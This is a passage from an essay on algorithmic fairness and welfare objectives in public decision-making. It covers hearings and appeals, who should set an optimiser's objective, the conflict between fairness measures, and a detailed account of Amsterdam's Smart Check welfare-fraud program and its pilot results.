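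If the choice is left open, a government that treats taxes on a par as interchangeable could replace the 15% tax and its extra payment with the 36% tax after one election. After the next, it could return to the 15% tax without the payment. Both workers would then have less than they started with, although neither change looked like a mistake. Sticking to a commitment or using a single score would prevent this.

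Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, extend Chang's idea from one person to groups with different interests and unequal power. They distinguish uncertainty about a standard, which a system could reduce by learning more, from cases where people have no agreed standard for it to learn. They think developers shouldn't settle such cases for other people, and should treat dissent as a sign that the system's design needs to change. But people can disagree without anyone finding the choice hard. Carl may be certain that Nina should pay more tax than he does, while Nina is certain that she shouldn't. They need a way to settle the dispute whether or not any of their values are on a par.

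### Reasons, hearings and appeals

Suppose a tax office rejects Carl's claim for the costs of running his van. It could explain why and let him show his receipts, or it could just send him the bill. If the receipts don't qualify, he pays the same amount in both cases, so an objective based on after-tax incomes gives both the same score. Many people would say the office treated him fairly only in the first case.

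Hearings can score well under an ordinary objective because they catch mistakes. Suppose the office wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 claims, which costs each of those people $2,000. Hearings cost $50,000 in total and correct 80 of the mistakes, which returns $160,000. An optimiser that counts every dollar wrongly taken as a dollar of harm will keep the hearings. If better software then cuts the mistakes to 10 and hearings correct eight of them, the hearings return only $16,000 and the optimiser will abolish them. Someone who thinks the state owes people a hearing would still keep them.

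*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) lists a lack of explanations and appeals among the main reasons automated decisions keep harming people. One of the worst cases was in the Netherlands, where the national government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, and the government resigned in 2021, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. Most of the parents were migrants or children of migrants, so unequal treatment was part of the problem. But equal error rates would not have helped a wrongly accused parent who had no effective way to appeal.

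A ministry could treat procedures as constraints, conditions that a policy must meet before the optimiser considers its score. Laufer and colleagues note that modellers often handle fairness this way. The ministry might consider only taxes that officials can explain, a rule that could have excluded the AI Economist's schedule, whose highest rates were in the middle. It might also require a hearing for everyone whose claim it rejects. The optimiser then couldn't abolish hearings to save money, even if they caught few mistakes.

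A constraint can guarantee that a hearing takes place, but it is harder to guarantee a good one. The office could meet the requirement with five-minute hearings before an official who never changes a decision. If the ministry required officials to overturn a certain share of decisions, they might overturn correct ones to reach it. Hearings also cost money that could have gone to taxpayers, so the ministry still has to judge how much to spend on them. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, everyone might in some cases prefer to skip the hearings and share the savings.

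Some complaints about procedure can't be written as constraints. If people object that they had no say in the objective, the optimiser can't satisfy them by choosing a different tax.

### Who may write the objective

Laufer and colleagues argue that optimising a decision doesn't make it legitimate. A model assumes a decision-maker who controls certain variables, but doesn't represent whether they should control them. In one of their examples, the model represents a regulator's fine as a single dollar amount, although real fines result from complicated bureaucratic deliberation. Similarly, a model of taxation has a planner who sets the rates, while a real tax must pass through a parliament whose members can demand changes. If a technical team chooses the welfare weights, it takes over part of parliament's job.

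Parliament could vote on the objective instead. Tax laws already contain exact rates, so a law could contain a welfare weight too. Thoma (2023), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, argues that such a democratic choice would still leave a problem, because once the state measures only what the majority cares about, people with other values lack the figures they need to argue their case or hold the government to account.

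Thoma's main example is the British consumer price index, which weights each household by its spending. Suppose prices rise by 10% for a household that spends £20,000 a year and by 5% for one that spends £80,000. The index rises by 6%, whereas counting the two households equally would give 7.5%. Anti-poverty campaigners complained that the index understated the rising cost of living for the poorest households, partly because it left out many of the cheap products those households buy. The campaigners had to rely on anecdotes against opponents who could quote an official statistic.

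Thoma recommends publishing several measures side by side, or letting people adjust the weights in a measure and see the result. A ministry could do both and still use one objective to choose a tax. The argument from authority therefore gives citizens a strong claim to choose the objective and to get the information they need to challenge it, but it doesn't show that a ministry should do without an objective.

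### Amsterdam's definition of fairness

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a program called Smart Check to choose the applications worth investigating. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the program's aims were to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of the applications it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than caseworkers.

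The program was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to give each application a risk score, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. It also planned for one employee to check each flag, another to investigate, and a third to make the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public description of the program.

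The city still had to say what it meant by treating groups fairly. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, compared four measures for the original version of the program. In the table, "innocent" means that a human reviewer saw no need for an investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group with the worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
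| Innocent and flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Flagged, as a share of innocent applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Innocent, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the measure in the last row, which it thought was more about the efficiency of the program's predictions than about harm to vulnerable people.

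Even if the two groups had scored equally on the city's measure, innocent people would have faced unequal risks. The figures in the table imply that reviewers considered about 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones worth investigating. If the program had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant, because innocent people made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. The city also admitted that its labels were partly subjective. If staff were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the difference between 47% and 60% came from bias.

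### Why the measures conflict

A program usually can't make all of these measures equal at once. Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of flagged people are true cases and the program misses 20% of true cases. In the first group, 50 of every 100 people are true cases. The program catches 40 of them and flags 50 people in total, so it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 innocent people, a false alarm rate of 20%. In the second group, 20 of every 100 people are true cases. The program catches 16 of them and flags 20 people in total, so it wrongly flags 4 of the 80 innocent people, a false alarm rate of 5%.

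In general,

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

where p is the share of the group who are true cases, v is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and m is the share of true cases the program misses. If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates have to differ too, unless the program never flags an innocent person or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship to analyse the dispute over COMPAS's predictions of reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores.

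The city could equalise the false alarm rates, but then flags would be more reliable for one group than for the other. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of innocent people in both groups and still missed 20% of true cases, 94% of flagged people in the first group would be true cases, compared with 80% in the second. An investigator would then have good reason to take a flag on someone from the first group more seriously, which is also a kind of unequal treatment.

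Better predictions can narrow several gaps at once, so the proofs don't show that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, as Lighthouse Reports writes. If 90% of flagged people in both groups were true cases and the program missed 10% of true cases in each, the groups' false alarm rates would be 10% and 2.5%, and the gap between them would fall from 15 percentage points to 7.5. But a city can't always improve its predictions, and until it does, it has to decide which inequality matters most.

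### What the pilot found

In the city's 2022 test, the original program was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and did the reverse among innocent applicants.

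On the city's chosen measure, this removed almost all of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But among flagged applicants, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share who were innocent grew substantially. The program had also been more likely to flag innocent full-time parents than innocent people without children, and that gap grew too. Parents couldn't have complained about it because the city hadn't checked for bias against them, which supports Thoma's point about measurement.

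In 2023 the city ran the program on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The program was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

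Chance may have contributed to the gap. If the program had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women in the pilot, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would arise about 8% of the time even if the program treated men and women alike. On its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the city describes the bias test as inconclusive. It also reports that the program seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. The journalists, however, found that it was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

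Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain that the program didn't discriminate. Some staff wanted another year to improve it. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although it had found in its own tests that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the program, pointed out that returning to a biased process was also a decision.

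The city later made plans to study that process. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, officials proposed adding random checks to those that staff start because something looks suspicious. Like the IRS's random audits, the random checks could reveal mistakes among people nobody had suspected.

Some objections to Smart Check would have applied even if its error rates had been equal for every group. In March 2022 an advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates asked the city to stop the project. They argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and other variables in response but went ahead. Members of the elected city council learned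 of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and nobody asked them to vote on it. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city who opposed the program, asked why the city didn't build one to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

### Whether formal definitions have helped

Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that research on formal definitions of fairness has done little to prevent harm. The definitions compare groups, so they can't show whether a system treats anyone properly. If COMPAS had the same error rates for Black and white defendants, it would still help courts decide whether to jail people for crimes they hadn't committed yet, which some people consider unjust in itself.

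Hiring software can pass tests for bias without predicting who will do a job well. A program that scored candidates at random would pass many of these tests. Companies that sell hiring software often advertise that it has passed such tests, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether it predicts job performance. One program gave a candidate's video much higher scores when journalists added a bookshelf to the background. Employers also use such software mostly for low-paid jobs, a kind of inequality that doesn't appear when researchers examine one program at a time.

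This evidence comes from selected cases, so it can't show how often formal definitions have helped. Narayanan cites some successes, such as Amazon dropping a program for screening job applications because of gender bias, and British police changing a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan also says it is hard to test whether work on fairness measures delays deeper reform.

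The textbook recommends using fairness measures to diagnose problems and never as constraints. The research on American tax audits supports using them for diagnosis, because researchers traced a racial gap in audit rates to the IRS's choice of target without having to decide that audit rates should be equal. The advice never to use them as constraints is more debatable. Amsterdam removed one gap during training and found the opposite gap in the pilot, which shows that a constraint can fail when conditions change. But a city that rejects all constraints still has to decide how large a gap it will tolerate before it stops using a program.

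### The case for writing an objective anyway

A ministry can't avoid choosing a tax, since keeping the current one is also a choice. If it can rank a list of taxes consistently, it can give them scores, starting with 1 for the worst. In the two-worker economy, each efficient tax is the best one for some pair of welfare weights. A government that sets a rate of 30% acts as if the low-wage worker's utility counted 3.3 times as much as the other worker's, even if its ministers refuse to assign numbers to anyone's interests.

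A government that refuses to compare the weights implied by its different decisions can miss chances to help some people without making others worse off, as with the bus line in Hendren's argument. So even an official who dislikes putting weights on people should want to know which weights those decisions imply.

This argument applies only to consistent choices, and Sher showed that some ideas of fairness rank taxes in a cycle, with each tax fairer than the next and the last fairer than the first. The weights also don't have to be anyone's reason for choosing a tax. A judge's sentences might fit a formula, but a defendant could still reasonably ask for the judge's reasons. So the argument shows that a ministry can't escape trade-offs, but it leaves open whether a formula can replace the reasons the ministry owes taxpayers.

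The best practical reason to state an objective is that people can then criticise it. Amsterdam's caseworkers had no written rule for deciding whom to suspect, and the city measured their bias only because it was building a program to replace them. After the city had chosen a measure and released its code, outsiders could point out what the measure left out. But having an objective wasn't enough on its own. Rotterdam also used a program to look for welfare fraud, and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the program flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency had never audited its program for bias either.

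Publishing an objective also does little for people who don't know that a program has singled them out. A motion put to the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, called on the government to tell people whenever an automated system had helped select them for a fraud check. It also stated that people should always be able to object to the decision and to the risk indicators behind it.
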